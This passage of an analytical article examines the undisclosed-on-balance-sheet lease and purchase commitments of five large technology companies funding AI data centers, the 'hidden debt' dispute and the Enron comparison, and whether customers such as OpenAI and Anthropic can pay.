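Alphabet generated $45.8 billion from operations in the first quarter and spent $35.7 billion on property and equipment. It also bought the cybersecurity company Wiz for $29.5 billion and raised $31.4 billion from new borrowing. Like Meta, it bought back no shares, though it had spent $15.1 billion on buybacks in the first quarter of 2025.

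Alphabet's net income of $62.6 billion makes it look richer in cash than it was. Increases in the value of its shareholdings, mainly in private companies, contributed $36.9 billion, more than half of its pre-tax gain from outside ordinary operations. Alphabet can't use those gains to pay suppliers unless it sells the shares. Its operating income of $39.7 billion is a better guide to its ability to pay, and was still about 50 times the quarter's interest cost of roughly $0.8 billion.

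Fortune (2026) put Alphabet's obligations at 3.4% of its stock market value of about $3.6 trillion, counting leases that had not yet started but apparently not purchase commitments. Alphabet's borrowings, leases and purchase commitments as of March were about 14% of that value. That is still low, although market value can fall quickly and is not money the company can use to pay its bills.

### Amazon

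Amazon had the smallest commitments of the five, with $106 billion of uncommenced leases and $104 billion of purchase commitments.

Amazon's total is lower than Alphabet's partly because Amazon leaves out open orders that it can generally cancel, while Alphabet includes open orders. Without the $99.7 billion that is probably mostly such orders, Alphabet's total would be about $308 billion, still well above Amazon's.

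It is also harder to tell how much of Amazon's total is for AI. Its purchase commitments include energy, film and television content, equipment and software, and its quarterly report does not give a separate amount for each. Amazon also rents many warehouses, so some of the unopened buildings may not be for computing.

Amazon reported electricity contracts for about 200 million megawatt-hours that it must regularly revalue, with an average of about 15 years left. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that much power would cost $10 billion, a small part of Amazon's total commitments. Amazon can generally cancel these contracts by paying a fixed penalty.

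#### When the payments fall due

Amazon is the only one of the five that publishes a full schedule of payments for each of the next five years, according to MBI Deep Dives. The SEC used to require a table of contractual obligations in every annual report but dropped the rule in November 2020. Amazon kept publishing one. This is the schedule for the end of 2025, from Amazon's note on its commitments:

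| Billions of dollars due | Uncommenced leases | Purchase commitments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 25.7 |
| 2027 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| 2028 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 13.6 |
| 2029 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| 2030 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| After 2030 | 61.7 | 35.5 | 97.2 |
| **Total** | **96.4** | **84.8** | **181.1** |

More than half of Amazon's commitments were due after 2030. The largest amount due in a single year, $25.7 billion, was about 17% of its operating cash flow. The commitments look much more manageable year by year than as a total.

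Amazon has more difficulty paying for what it builds and buys now. In the 12 months to March 2026, it generated $148.5 billion from operations and spent $151.0 billion on property and equipment. It borrowed partly to cover its other needs, selling $37.0 billion of dollar bonds and €14.5 billion of euro bonds in March alone. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion in three months.

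Amazon could easily afford the interest. Its interest expense was $0.8 billion in the first quarter, compared with $23.9 billion of operating income. It also had $143.1 billion of cash and securities, more than its borrowings.

### Growth at each company

Oracle accounted for no more than about 4% of the five companies' commitments in fiscal 2022 and 17% by mid-2026. More recent filings show how quickly the others were growing:

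| Company | Earlier amount | Later amount | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, all commitments | $9 billion or less (May 2022) | $273.3 billion (May 2026) | over 7% |
| Meta, all commitments | $65.3 billion (March 2025) | $420.6 billion (March 2026) | 17% |
| Alphabet, leases only | $42.6 billion (September 2025) | $75.6 billion (March 2026) | 10% |
| Microsoft, leases only | $92.7 billion (June 2025) | $196.6 billion (March 2026) | 9% |
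| Amazon, all commitments | $181.1 billion (December 2025) | $210 billion (March 2026) | 5% |

Oracle's commitments grew thirtyfold in four years, partly because it had promised so little in 2022. Meta added about $355 billion of commitments in one year, more than Oracle added in those four. A few big contracts can change these growth rates a lot.

### The same lease at Oracle and Microsoft

If Oracle and Microsoft each signed another $100 billion of data-center leases, paid evenly over 15 years, each would owe $6.7 billion a year in rent. That is 21% of Oracle's annual operating cash flow and 5% of Microsoft's.

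The leases they have signed show a similar difference. Spread over 15 years, Microsoft's leases that have not yet started would cost about $13 billion a year, or 10% of its operating cash flow. Oracle's would cost about $17 billion a year, or 54% of its operating cash flow.

If the customer for the new data centers stopped paying, Microsoft could cover the rent from its other businesses while it looked for another customer or used the computers itself. Oracle was already spending more than it brought in, so it would have to borrow, sell shares, use its savings or build less. Borrowing one year's rent at the 6.85% it paid on its 40-year bonds would add more than $450 million to its annual interest costs. Oracle would probably have to pay a higher rate, because lenders would know it had lost the customer.

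Yet Oracle would report a smaller lease liability than Microsoft, because it would discount the rent at a higher rate. At 6.5%, the liability for $100 billion of rent would be about $63 billion when the buildings opened. At 4.5%, a plausible rate for Microsoft, it would be about $72 billion.

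## The dispute over "hidden debt", July and August 2026

Two days after Nikkei published its estimate, the technology critic Ed Zitron called the finding "a corporate scandal" on the podcast Prof G Markets. "This should be a shareholder riot," he said, according to Benzinga's *Big Tech's Off-Balance-Sheet AI Debt Reportedly Tops $1.65 Trillion* (2026). Other critics compared the five companies with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Defenders replied that the commitments were public, that much of the total was not debt, and that customers had already agreed to pay for the new data centers.

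### The comparison with Enron

The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* accused the companies of using "the trick that toppled Enron". TechRadar's *Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Oracle 'are hiding an estimated $1.65 trillion'* also made the comparison to Enron but noted that the accounting is legal when companies apply it correctly. Thurrott's *The $martest Guys in the Room* called the practices "fraudulent".

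Enron had kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt in separate entities, where its investors and lenders could not see it. Under the rules of the time, a company could generally leave such an entity off its balance sheet if outsiders put up at least 3% of the entity's capital, and some of Enron's entities failed even that test. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran others and made money from their deals with the company. Several of these entities promised to cover losses on Enron's investments, so Enron did not report the losses. But the entities relied on Enron's own shares to back that promise, and could not pay when the share price fell. In November 2001 Enron corrected several years of accounts, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

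Much of the comparison with Enron came from a Bloomberg Law article, *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* (Iacone, 2026). The article was about the vehicles that Alphabet and Meta use to finance data centers and energy equipment, a narrower subject than Nikkei's total. Tom Selling, an accounting consultant, told Iacone that the accounting treatment was in fashion, and asked what would happen if one of the companies "was a house of cards and was propping itself up" with it. The Next Web and TechRadar both put his remark beside Nikkei's $1.65 trillion, and The Next Web wrote that the money was "tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles".

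Almost none of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion is borrowing by special purpose vehicles (SPVs). The total rebuilt from company filings consists of leases on unfinished buildings and contracts for purchases and construction, and it includes no SPV bonds. If Meta had to add the $27.3 billion borrowed for its Hyperion data center to its balance sheet, that amount would equal less than 2% of Nikkei's figure. The $120 billion that the Financial Times counted in SPVs in December 2025, some of it for companies outside the five, would equal about 7%.

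The companies had also published the amounts. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Bloomberg Law that Enron's crime wasn't having special purpose vehicles but "hiding them". He is mostly right, though Enron did mention its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in the notes to its accounts. Its annual report called Fastow only "a senior officer" and described the deals so vaguely that few readers could follow them. Kam Leung of Finterm reproduced Nikkei's total from the five companies' filings in two days, but nobody could have worked out what Enron owed from its filings.

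The comparison is stronger for the vehicles themselves. Whether Meta must consolidate Hyperion depends on a judgment about who controls the most important decisions, and Meta's auditor found that judgment hard to check. Selling worried that a weak company would use such judgments to look strong. Meta doesn't fit that description, because it has a large cash flow and more savings than borrowings. Oracle's finances are much weaker, but most of its commitments are ordinary leases that it discloses.

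#### An older example

Gene Marks, an accountant and columnist, offered a different precedent in his Guardian column *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?* (Marks, 2026). He recalled that his biggest client of the mid-1980s, the biotechnology company Centocor, set up partnerships that raised money from outside investors to develop drugs. Centocor kept a minority stake and the exclusive right to use the results, and the partnerships' debt stayed off its balance sheet. Some of the drugs failed in trials and the investors lost money, but there was no panic. The method later fell out of use because companies found cheaper ways to raise money.

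Marks thought data centers were a safer investment than experimental drugs, because a building is still there if its owner's plans fail. He also pointed to strong demand. According to the property firm CBRE, the vacancy rate at North American data centers fell to a record low of 1.4% in 2025, even though developers increased capacity by 36% that year.

Both points are weaker than they look. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the biotechnology partnerships, a tiny fraction of what technology companies are committing. Most of the cost of an AI data center is equipment that lasts four to six years, so much of the investment would be lost in a long slump even if the buildings survived. The vacancy rate shows that tenants have rented the space, but not whether they earn enough from it to pay the rent. Marks himself expected some lenders to lose money, but he was answering the charge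 of fraud, and he was right about that.

### How hidden the commitments were

Nikkei's article was milder than much of the coverage. Yamada called the accounting "a legitimate practice" and said only that it could make the risks hard for retail investors to recognize. An article in The Wire similarly said the commitments were not concealed, but that most investors and headline writers looked elsewhere.

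This is a fair complaint. A company's quarterly results usually lead with revenue and profit. Investors have to search the notes to find its commitments, and each company reports them in its own way. Small shareholders probably won't try to do this, though professional analysts can.

In *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, published in his newsletter, Zitron wrote that leaving out leases and commitments that have not begun is "totally fine accountancy-wise". His complaint was about the size of the obligations and whether AI would ever earn enough to pay for them. That is a business forecast, which could be right even if every company's accounts were perfect.

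### Whether the commitments are debt

Leung counted only the companies' $430 billion of borrowings as debt. He proposed calling Nikkei's $1.65 trillion "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", though he accepted that some of it was "economically debt-like".

The long leases resemble debt the most. In the earlier example, a company rented a data center for $100 million a year for 15 years and recorded a liability of $1.04 billion at handover. If it had instead borrowed that amount at 5% to buy the building and repaid the loan in 15 equal annual installments, it would also have paid $100 million a year. In both cases it would owe the money even if it had no use for the building. For this reason, The Wire's article called leasing through a partly owned venture "economically almost identical" to borrowing.

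A lease differs from a loan with the same payments in three ways. The borrower owns the building after 15 years, and the tenant doesn't. If the developer never finishes the building, the tenant will usually owe no rent, but a borrower must still repay its loan. If the tenant goes bankrupt, US law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth, while bondholders can claim everything they lent. A lease is therefore somewhat less risky for the tenant, but a healthy company that can't cancel it is just as obliged to make the monthly payments as it would be with a loan.

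Moody's took much the same view. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that Moody's put the companies' off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction, and called them debt-equivalent liabilities. The $820 billion nearly matches Leung's figure for uncommenced leases, so Moody's and Leung apparently agreed on the amount. Leung's concession about debt-like commitments leaves little disagreement about the leases.

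Purchase contracts are different, because the buyer of a server usually pays for it once. Tom's Hardware wrote that the commitments were technically not debt but behaved like it. That is a poor description of an order for chips due next spring, but it fits a take-or-pay contract for electricity or computing power much better, since the buyer may owe minimum payments for many years. An order is harder to manage than a bond in one respect, because a company can usually sell a new bond to repay an old one but needs cash on the day to pay a supplier.

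Benzinga added Nikkei's two figures together and put the companies' total obligations at around $3 trillion. That is far too high as a measure of debt. Someone who treats all leases as debt, but not purchase orders, could add up:

- $430 billion of borrowings
- $307 billion of leases already in use at the end of 2025
- about $568 billion for the uncommenced leases, assuming 15-year terms and a 5% discount rate

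That comes to about $1.3 trillion. This is less than half of Benzinga's total but three times the companies' borrowings, so the size of the debt depends heavily on what is counted.

Most of the five companies don't look overextended even on the critics' definition of debt. Michael Lebowitz of RIA Advisors counted every commitment as debt and got a total of about 1.0 times shareholders' equity at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, about 2.1 times at Meta and more than 10 times at Oracle. His article in Advisor Perspectives gives an average of 0.75 to 0.95 for companies in the S&P 500 share index, but that average leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would compare better if it included them, though Meta and Oracle would still stand out.

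### The backlog defense

The companies' main defense was that customers had already signed up. 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nikkei's article, reports that the companies expect future revenue to cover the commitments. Nikkei reported a $1.45 trillion backlog for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon as of the end of March. Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services (AWS) had denied that Amazon was speculating.

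AWS accounted for $364 billion of the three companies' combined backlog, according to Evans (2026) in *Explosive AI Demand Pushes Hyperscaler Backlog to $2.1 Trillion*, and Alphabet accounted for $462 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic May Account for 40% of Alphabet's $462B Cloud Backlog*. That leaves about $624 billion for Microsoft, close to the $625 billion that Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in February.

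This seems reassuring, because the same three companies had promised to pay only about $957 billion. Their cloud businesses were also growing fast, with second-quarter revenue up 43% at Microsoft's Azure, 37% at AWS and 82% at Google Cloud, according to *AI基建万亿美元订单托底 云厂商分化加剧* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Garman could reasonably say that Amazon was building for customers it already had.

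But backlog is revenue, not profit, and to earn it the companies must also pay for electricity, staff and the data centers they already run. 中财网 put the average time to fulfill the customer contracts at five to ten years, while some of the leases last 25 or 30. If a customer leaves after seven years, the cloud company has to find another customer for the rest of the lease.

The defense also does not apply to Meta, which had the largest commitments of the five companies and was not included in the $1.45 trillion. Meta uses its data centers mainly for its own products, so it depends on advertising revenue rather than contracts with cloud customers. That revenue is large, but no customer has committed to providing it for the next ten years.

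#### Two customers

Much of the backlog came from two AI developers. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion, or about $281 billion. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reportedly agreed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, which could be 43% of Alphabet's backlog. Those two amounts equal about a third of the $1.45 trillion, not counting anything either developer had promised to Amazon.

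The Information estimated that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic made up more than half of about $2 trillion of backlog at the major cloud companies (quoted in Parekh, *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*). The $2 trillion total is larger than Nikkei's partly because it covers more companies. Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May, nearly half of it reportedly from OpenAI.

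The technology writer Bob Evans thought this worry was overdone. By August, the combined backlog of Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud and AWS had reached $2.33 trillion, and Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, criticized "professional hand-wringers" for ignoring the companies' broad range of customers. He has a point, because the other half of the backlog would still be about $1 trillion. But a cloud company could have a problem even if its other customers kept paying. It may have leased a particular campus for OpenAI, and it would still owe the rent on that campus if OpenAI stopped paying.

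### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

In November, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gave a better idea of how much the two developers had promised. It counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, using the maximum amount where a contract has a cap. Oracle and Microsoft were each due about $300 billion in all, and Amazon $248 billion.

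#### OpenAI

By the end of September, OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, according to figures it gave investors, which the Financial Times published on October 8. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Most of the gap arose because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable.

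OpenAI's contracts equal nearly 15 years of its revenue at $50 billion a year. Its reported $300 billion contract with Oracle would cost an average of $60 billion a year if it runs for five years, which is more than OpenAI's annual revenue. OpenAI therefore needs to grow very quickly, keep raising money from investors, or both. Zitron expected it to raise $122 billion in 2026, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. That would cover two years of average payments to Oracle and leave almost nothing for Microsoft or anyone else.

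OpenAI doesn't owe Oracle the full payments yet, because it pays for computing power as it becomes available. By Zitron's count, only about 400 of the 7,100 megawatts that Oracle needs for the contract were running in the summer. Construction delays postpone both OpenAI's bills and Oracle's revenue. If OpenAI runs short of money, the problem may not show up in Oracle's accounts until many more of the buildings have opened and their leases have started.

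AIStockWire found no public information on whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of its contracts. The remaining $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, is partly cancelable. Cancellation terms matter most if OpenAI has the money but no longer wants the computers. If it can't pay, its suppliers would need to find another customer even if the contracts couldn't be canceled.

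#### Anthropic

Anthropic's finances are easier to check because it filed to go public. Its November 2 filing disclosed $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, and an amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to conditions or termination rights. The total is higher than AIStockWire's because it includes contracts signed after September and leases on data centers that have not yet opened.

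EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount due |
|---|---|
| 12 months from September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Up to December 31, 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | about $449 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. But its revenue had grown 47% in a single quarter, so the annual total would very likely be higher unless growth stopped almost at once. Anthropic also has other costs, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

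The payments are harder to cover in the following years. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic must pay about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its revenue would have to rise roughly 70% from the third-quarter rate to cover those payments alone. That is plausible for a company growing 47% a quarter, but growth had already slowed from about 144% the quarter before.

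In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must order computing power years before it knows how much revenue that power will bring in. It may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and it may be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. Taken literally, this means he saw about a one-in-ten chance that growth would be slower than the plan allowed for. The actual chance would be higher if his forecasts were too optimistic.

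AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable. These include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. Anthropic can leave those deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem.

#### What a shortfall would mean for the cloud companies

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw limited near-term risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He worried more about smaller companies that mainly rent out computing power, because they borrow at high rates and need demand to stay strong. They would face more pressure if the shortage of computing power eased.

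Some of these companies have hardly begun to deliver on their contracts. Nscale, a British data-center company, had contracts worth $103.4 billion at the end of August, of which only $2.6 billion was active. The total was more than 3,000 times its 2025 revenue of $33 million. Oracle's backlog was 9.9 times its annual revenue, and Microsoft's was a little over two times.

While computing power is scarce, a large cloud company that loses OpenAI can probably find another customer for the space. But OpenAI is most likely to fail if demand for AI is weaker than expected, which would also end the shortage. Technology companies and chipmakers have invested in the developers that buy from them, which makes it harder to tell how much demand would remain without that money.

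Zitron doubted that the demand could ever be large enough. He calculated that the planned data centers would need about $1.68 trillion of computing revenue a year to pay for themselves, while the world's software industry earns less than $800 billion. The comparison assumes that the money must come from something like today's software budgets. AI companies also hope to sell systems that do work companies now pay people to do, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising. But $1.68 trillion is more than 14 times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in September, so even a much lower estimate would require years of rapid growth.

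### How investors responded

Investors had begun to worry before Nikkei's article appeared. On July 9, S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, citing the risk from its AI expansion. According to Zitron, the downgrade led regulators in Port Washington, Wisconsin, to ask Oracle for a $7 billion guarantee to protect the public if the power supply for a planned data center went unfinished. The guarantee would cost Oracle about $100 million a year.

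Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% in the week Nikkei published the article. Benzinga linked the fall to Alphabet's free cash flow, which had turned negative for the first time, rather than to Nikkei's figure. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an "AI bubble burst" by the end of the year at about 17%. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, asked how long private equity and credit markets "can hold their breath".

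#### Bonds

The bond market showed clearer signs of strain. According to S&P Global, hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia had sold $225 billion of bonds so far in 2026, more than ten times the amount a year earlier. S&P said buyers were "growing leery" of the companies' fast-rising debt and were asking for a larger premium over risk-free bonds.

A $25 billion hyperscaler bond sale in July drew orders for only 1.6 times the amount on offer. The average for highly rated US companies in 2026 was about four times, according to Bloomberg figures that Zitron quoted. Earlier in the year, Alphabet received about $100 billion of orders for $20 billion of bonds.

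Zitron also pointed out that Alphabet's 100-year bond had lost 10% of its value. Higher interest rates on government bonds could explain a fall of that size even if investors had no new doubts about Alphabet, because the price of such a long bond is extremely sensitive to interest rates. If a 100-year bond pays 6% and the rate that investors demand rises by two-thirds of a percentage point, the price falls by about 10%.

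CoreWeave's bonds are a better sign of credit worries because they mature sooner and the comparison with government bonds removes the effect of changes in general interest rates. In June, the company sold $1.25 billion of bonds that yielded about 5.4 percentage points more than US government debt. Within weeks, the gap had widened to about 7.6 points.

#### Oracle and the other four

On August 10, Lebowitz responded to a reader who had asked whether Nikkei's figure changed his mind about a chart he had recently discussed. The chart showed that the annual cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default had risen from 1.15% to 1.62% of the amount insured. He had concluded that the increase was overwhelmingly due to Oracle. The other four companies had ratings of AA or better, and investors asked for no more extra interest on their bonds than on those of similar companies.

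He wrote that Nikkei's figure complicated this view but did not change it. Bond investors read the notes to company accounts, he argued, so bond prices already reflected the commitments. If the $1.65 trillion had frightened investors, Meta's and Microsoft's bonds should have fallen along with Oracle's.

The argument works well against the claim that investors had been fooled, but it is weaker evidence that the commitments are safe. Bond buyers have misjudged risks before, and the commitments were growing so fast that a filing could be badly out of date within months. Lebowitz also stressed that bond prices reflect only the chance of default. Meta could waste $100 billion on data centers and still pay its lenders in full, while its shareholders bore the loss.

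His findings differ slightly from S&P's. He described the extra interest on the four companies' bonds as relatively flat, while S&P said that hyperscalers were paying more. S&P's group was wider, and new bonds often have to offer slightly more interest than existing ones when companies are selling so many. Both could be right if investors were confident of repayment but already held nearly as many of these bonds as they wanted.

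Lebowitz thought the next thing to watch was whether rating agencies would start including the commitments in their measures of debt. Moody's had already taken a step toward this by calling them debt-equivalent, but it saw no imminent threat to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings. It also thought the companies had fundamentally changed. They had grown rich on software and services that needed modest investment, and were now becoming owners and tenants of very expensive physical assets.

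## Later filings and larger counts, July to December 2026

Yamada had warned that second-quarter results might raise Nikkei's total, and Alphabet's did almost immediately. Alphabet (2026) reported $811.0 billion of purchase commitments as of June 30, up from $332.4 billion three months earlier. Its uncommenced leases rose from $75.6 billion to $85.2 billion.

Putting the new figures into the total that Leung had rebuilt from the March filings gives:

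$1,650.7 billion + $478.6 billion of purchases + $9.6 billion of leases = $2,138.9 billion

Leung updated his article with the same result, $2.14 trillion. Alphabet's filing alone had raised the total for all five companies by 30%. Its purchase commitments had grown in three months by more than its annual revenue of about $440 billion.

Even the $2.14 trillion count was too low for the end of June, because it used Microsoft's lease figure from March, which was $132.5 billion lower than the June figure. It also left out a short-term lease of about $5.8 billion that Alphabet signed in June and reported separately.

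### What lay behind Alphabet's increase

Many accounts of the filing instead cited $707.0 billion, the part of the $811.0 billion that comes from contracts with more than a year left to run. That part had tripled from $232.7 billion in March. The remainder, probably mostly ordinary purchase orders, rose only from $99.7 billion to $104.0 billion. Almost all of the increase therefore came from long contracts, and Alphabet said that the "significant majority" of these were supply agreements.

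Alphabet had also changed what it disclosed, but before Nikkei's count. Alphabet's note for December 31, 2025 listed only $7.7 billion of commitments, all for content licenses. By March the note covered supply agreements and energy contracts as well. The commitments listed rose ninetyfold between the December note and the June one, partly because of the wider scope. Nikkei's total used the March figures, so it already included the supply agreements.

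New or enlarged contracts probably explain nearly all of the jump in Alphabet's commitments between its March and June filings. Alphabet described the commitments in nearly the same words both times, and in June it still said that it counted only minimum quantities and prices. It did drop the word "minimum" from the March phrase "fixed or minimum guaranteed commitments", which on its own could mean that it had started to count more than the minimum where a price or quantity can vary.

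In June, Alphabet sold $30.5 billion of common shares, including $10.0 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. That month it also sold $19.0 billion of preferred shares that will convert into common shares by 2029. In the same quarter, it sold bonds in euros, Canadian dollars and yen. Its cash and securities nearly doubled to $242.5 billion, more than the $200.7 billion of purchase commitments due within a year.

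### Morgan Stanley's count

In August, Morgan Stanley published a count of roughly $3 trillion for seven companies, the original five plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, this included $1.1 trillion of data-center leases that had not begun and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments for chips, memory and networking equipment. Those amounts total $2.8 trillion. The difference may be due to rounding or to items Axios did not list, such as guarantees.

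Morgan Stanley compared the total with about $770 billion of debt and leases on the companies' balance sheets. This is a better comparison than Nikkei's, which used total liabilities. It also makes the commitments look larger, at nearly four times the recorded debt and leases.

The lease figure fits the companies' filings. In June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of uncommenced leases, Meta about $279 billion and Alphabet $85.2 billion. Oracle had about $260 billion in May. Subtracting these from the lease figure leaves about $147 billion for Amazon, which is between the $106 billion it had in March and the $164.9 billion it had in September.

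Axios also reported that Google's purchase commitments had reached $707 billion, from $72.5 billion "in all of 2025". A commitment is an amount outstanding on a particular day, not a year's spending as that wording suggests. Morgan Stanley can't have taken the $72.5 billion from Alphabet's December note, which gave only the $7.7 billion for content. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of contract, so the increase from March to June is a safer measure of growth.

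#### Other counts in August

Several other organizations added up the same filings that month, or soon after:

| Count | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | $1.65 trillion |
| Leung, updated | The same five | $2.14 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley research | Large cloud companies | About $2 trillion |
| 9fin | The five, Nvidia and SpaceX | $2.7 trillion |
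| Morgan Stanley | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Roughly $3 trillion |
| Wall Street Journal | The five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX | Over $3 trillion |

The third figure comes from Wallstreetcn's *The "Source" of Massive Capital Expenditures* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that named Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as examples. The economic data site MacroMicro summarized the Wall Street Journal's count and put the four largest cloud companies' share at $2.4 trillion. In November the Federal Reserve also arrived at about $3 trillion.

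The totals differ mainly because the counts cover different companies and because some used newer filings. Nobody found a new kind of obligation in those few weeks. 9fin found that commitments were larger than on-balance-sheet obligations at every company in its group except SpaceX, and in some cases four to six times as large.

*AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, put capital spending by the seven companies in Morgan Stanley's total at $574 billion through June 2026, compared with about $243 billion at the end of 2024. KBRA considered growing off-balance-sheet commitments increasingly important to the companies' credit. If the $574 billion covers one year, Morgan Stanley's total equals about five years of spending at that rate.

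### What Nvidia and Broadcom add

Nvidia and Broadcom account for a fairly small part of Morgan Stanley's total. Axios attributes all the leases to the five hyperscalers, so the two chipmakers affect only the $1.7 trillion of purchases. With Alphabet's June figure included, the five hyperscalers' purchase commitments were about $1.3 trillion. That leaves roughly $400 billion for Nvidia, Broadcom and any orders the other hyperscalers added since Leung's figures. If Morgan Stanley counted only $707 billion for Alphabet, the remainder would be about $500 billion.

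So at least $2.3 trillion of the $2.8 trillion came from Nikkei's five companies. Most of the growth since July was their own.

#### One company's order and another's revenue

A purchase commitment is expected revenue for the supplier. Axios said the memory-chip maker Micron benefits from the hyperscalers' orders. Such commitments do not distort the total if the supplier is outside the group being counted, but Nvidia and Broadcom also sell to the hyperscalers, so including them in the group could distort it.

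This is the same double counting that occurs when Meta rents computing power from Oracle. If Meta orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of memory and manufacturing to make them, Morgan Stanley's total rises by $13 billion, although the group has promised only $3 billion to companies outside it.

If Nvidia let Meta cancel its order, Nvidia might still owe its suppliers $3 billion. Nvidia's own commitments therefore matter to a bank lending to it, but adding them to Meta's would overstate the cost of the AI buildout.

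The double counting would be much worse in a total that included AI developers. Anthropic had promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $278.5 billion for cloud computing, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), a page on Second Order by TKN, the investment site that also published Sean's guides. If Google ordered chips to serve Anthropic, both companies would report commitments tied to the same computers.

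#### Borrowing against the commitments

Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that suppliers and developers could borrow against leases, guarantees and purchase commitments from hyperscalers with good credit ratings, then build factories and data centers before the hyperscalers paid anything or recorded a liability.

For example, a memory maker with a five-year order from Alphabet might use it to borrow money for a new factory. The loan is debt, unlike Alphabet's commitment. Axios called this a sign that AI spending was more leveraged than people might realize. That is probably right for the industry as a whole, but it does not mean that Alphabet itself has borrowed more.

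Axios also noted that the companies might renegotiate some contracts and that it was unclear when they would spend the $3 trillion. The hyperscalers' September filings give more detail about the timing.

### Uncommenced leases reach $1.3 trillion

By November, the five companies' latest filings listed about $1,304 billion of uncommenced leases, according to Sean. This was 59% more than the $821.4 billion in Leung's July reconstruction. The figures for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are as of September 30, and Oracle's is as of August 31, when its most recent quarter ended.

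Alphabet's leases grew fastest in the latest quarter, by 53.2%. Its filings show the same increase, from $85.2 billion in June to $130.5 billion in September. Adding the separate $5.8 billion lease to the June figure would reduce the growth to 43%. The September total includes leases on energy infrastructure as well as data centers.

Meta had $355.73 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of September, almost double the $182.88 billion it had in March. Sean put growth in the September quarter at 27.5%, so the June figure must have been about $279 billion, up about 53% from March.

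Amazon had $164.9 billion. Subtracting the three companies' amounts from the total leaves about $653 billion for Microsoft and Oracle together. If Oracle's leases had stayed at about $260 billion, Microsoft's would have been about $393 billion, more than Meta's.

The leases start at very different times:

| Company | When the leases start |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Between September 2026 and May 2029 |
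| Alphabet | 2026 to 2031 |
| Microsoft | July 2026 to June 2034 |
| Meta | Late 2026 to 2036 |

Oracle has the least time to grow its revenue before its current uncommenced leases reach its balance sheet. All of them should be there within three years, unless the buildings are late, while Meta's will be added over a decade.

If all the leases lasted 15 years and the companies discounted them at 5%, as in the earlier estimate, $1,304 billion of payments would become liabilities of about $902 billion. The same calculation gave $568 billion in July.

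### How the companies count purchase commitments

Purchase commitments grew faster than leases but are harder to compare across companies. By September, Alphabet was counting open orders and the maximum amounts under variable contracts, while Meta and Amazon counted minimum amounts and left out orders they could cancel. Sean therefore argued against adding their totals.

Alphabet's September total of $924.4 billion included $802.1 billion of contracts with more than a year to run and about $122.3 billion of other commitments, mainly open purchase orders. The $802.1 billion included $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, which are bank promises to pay a supplier if Alphabet does not.

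Meta reported $454.52 billion, nearly twice its March figure.

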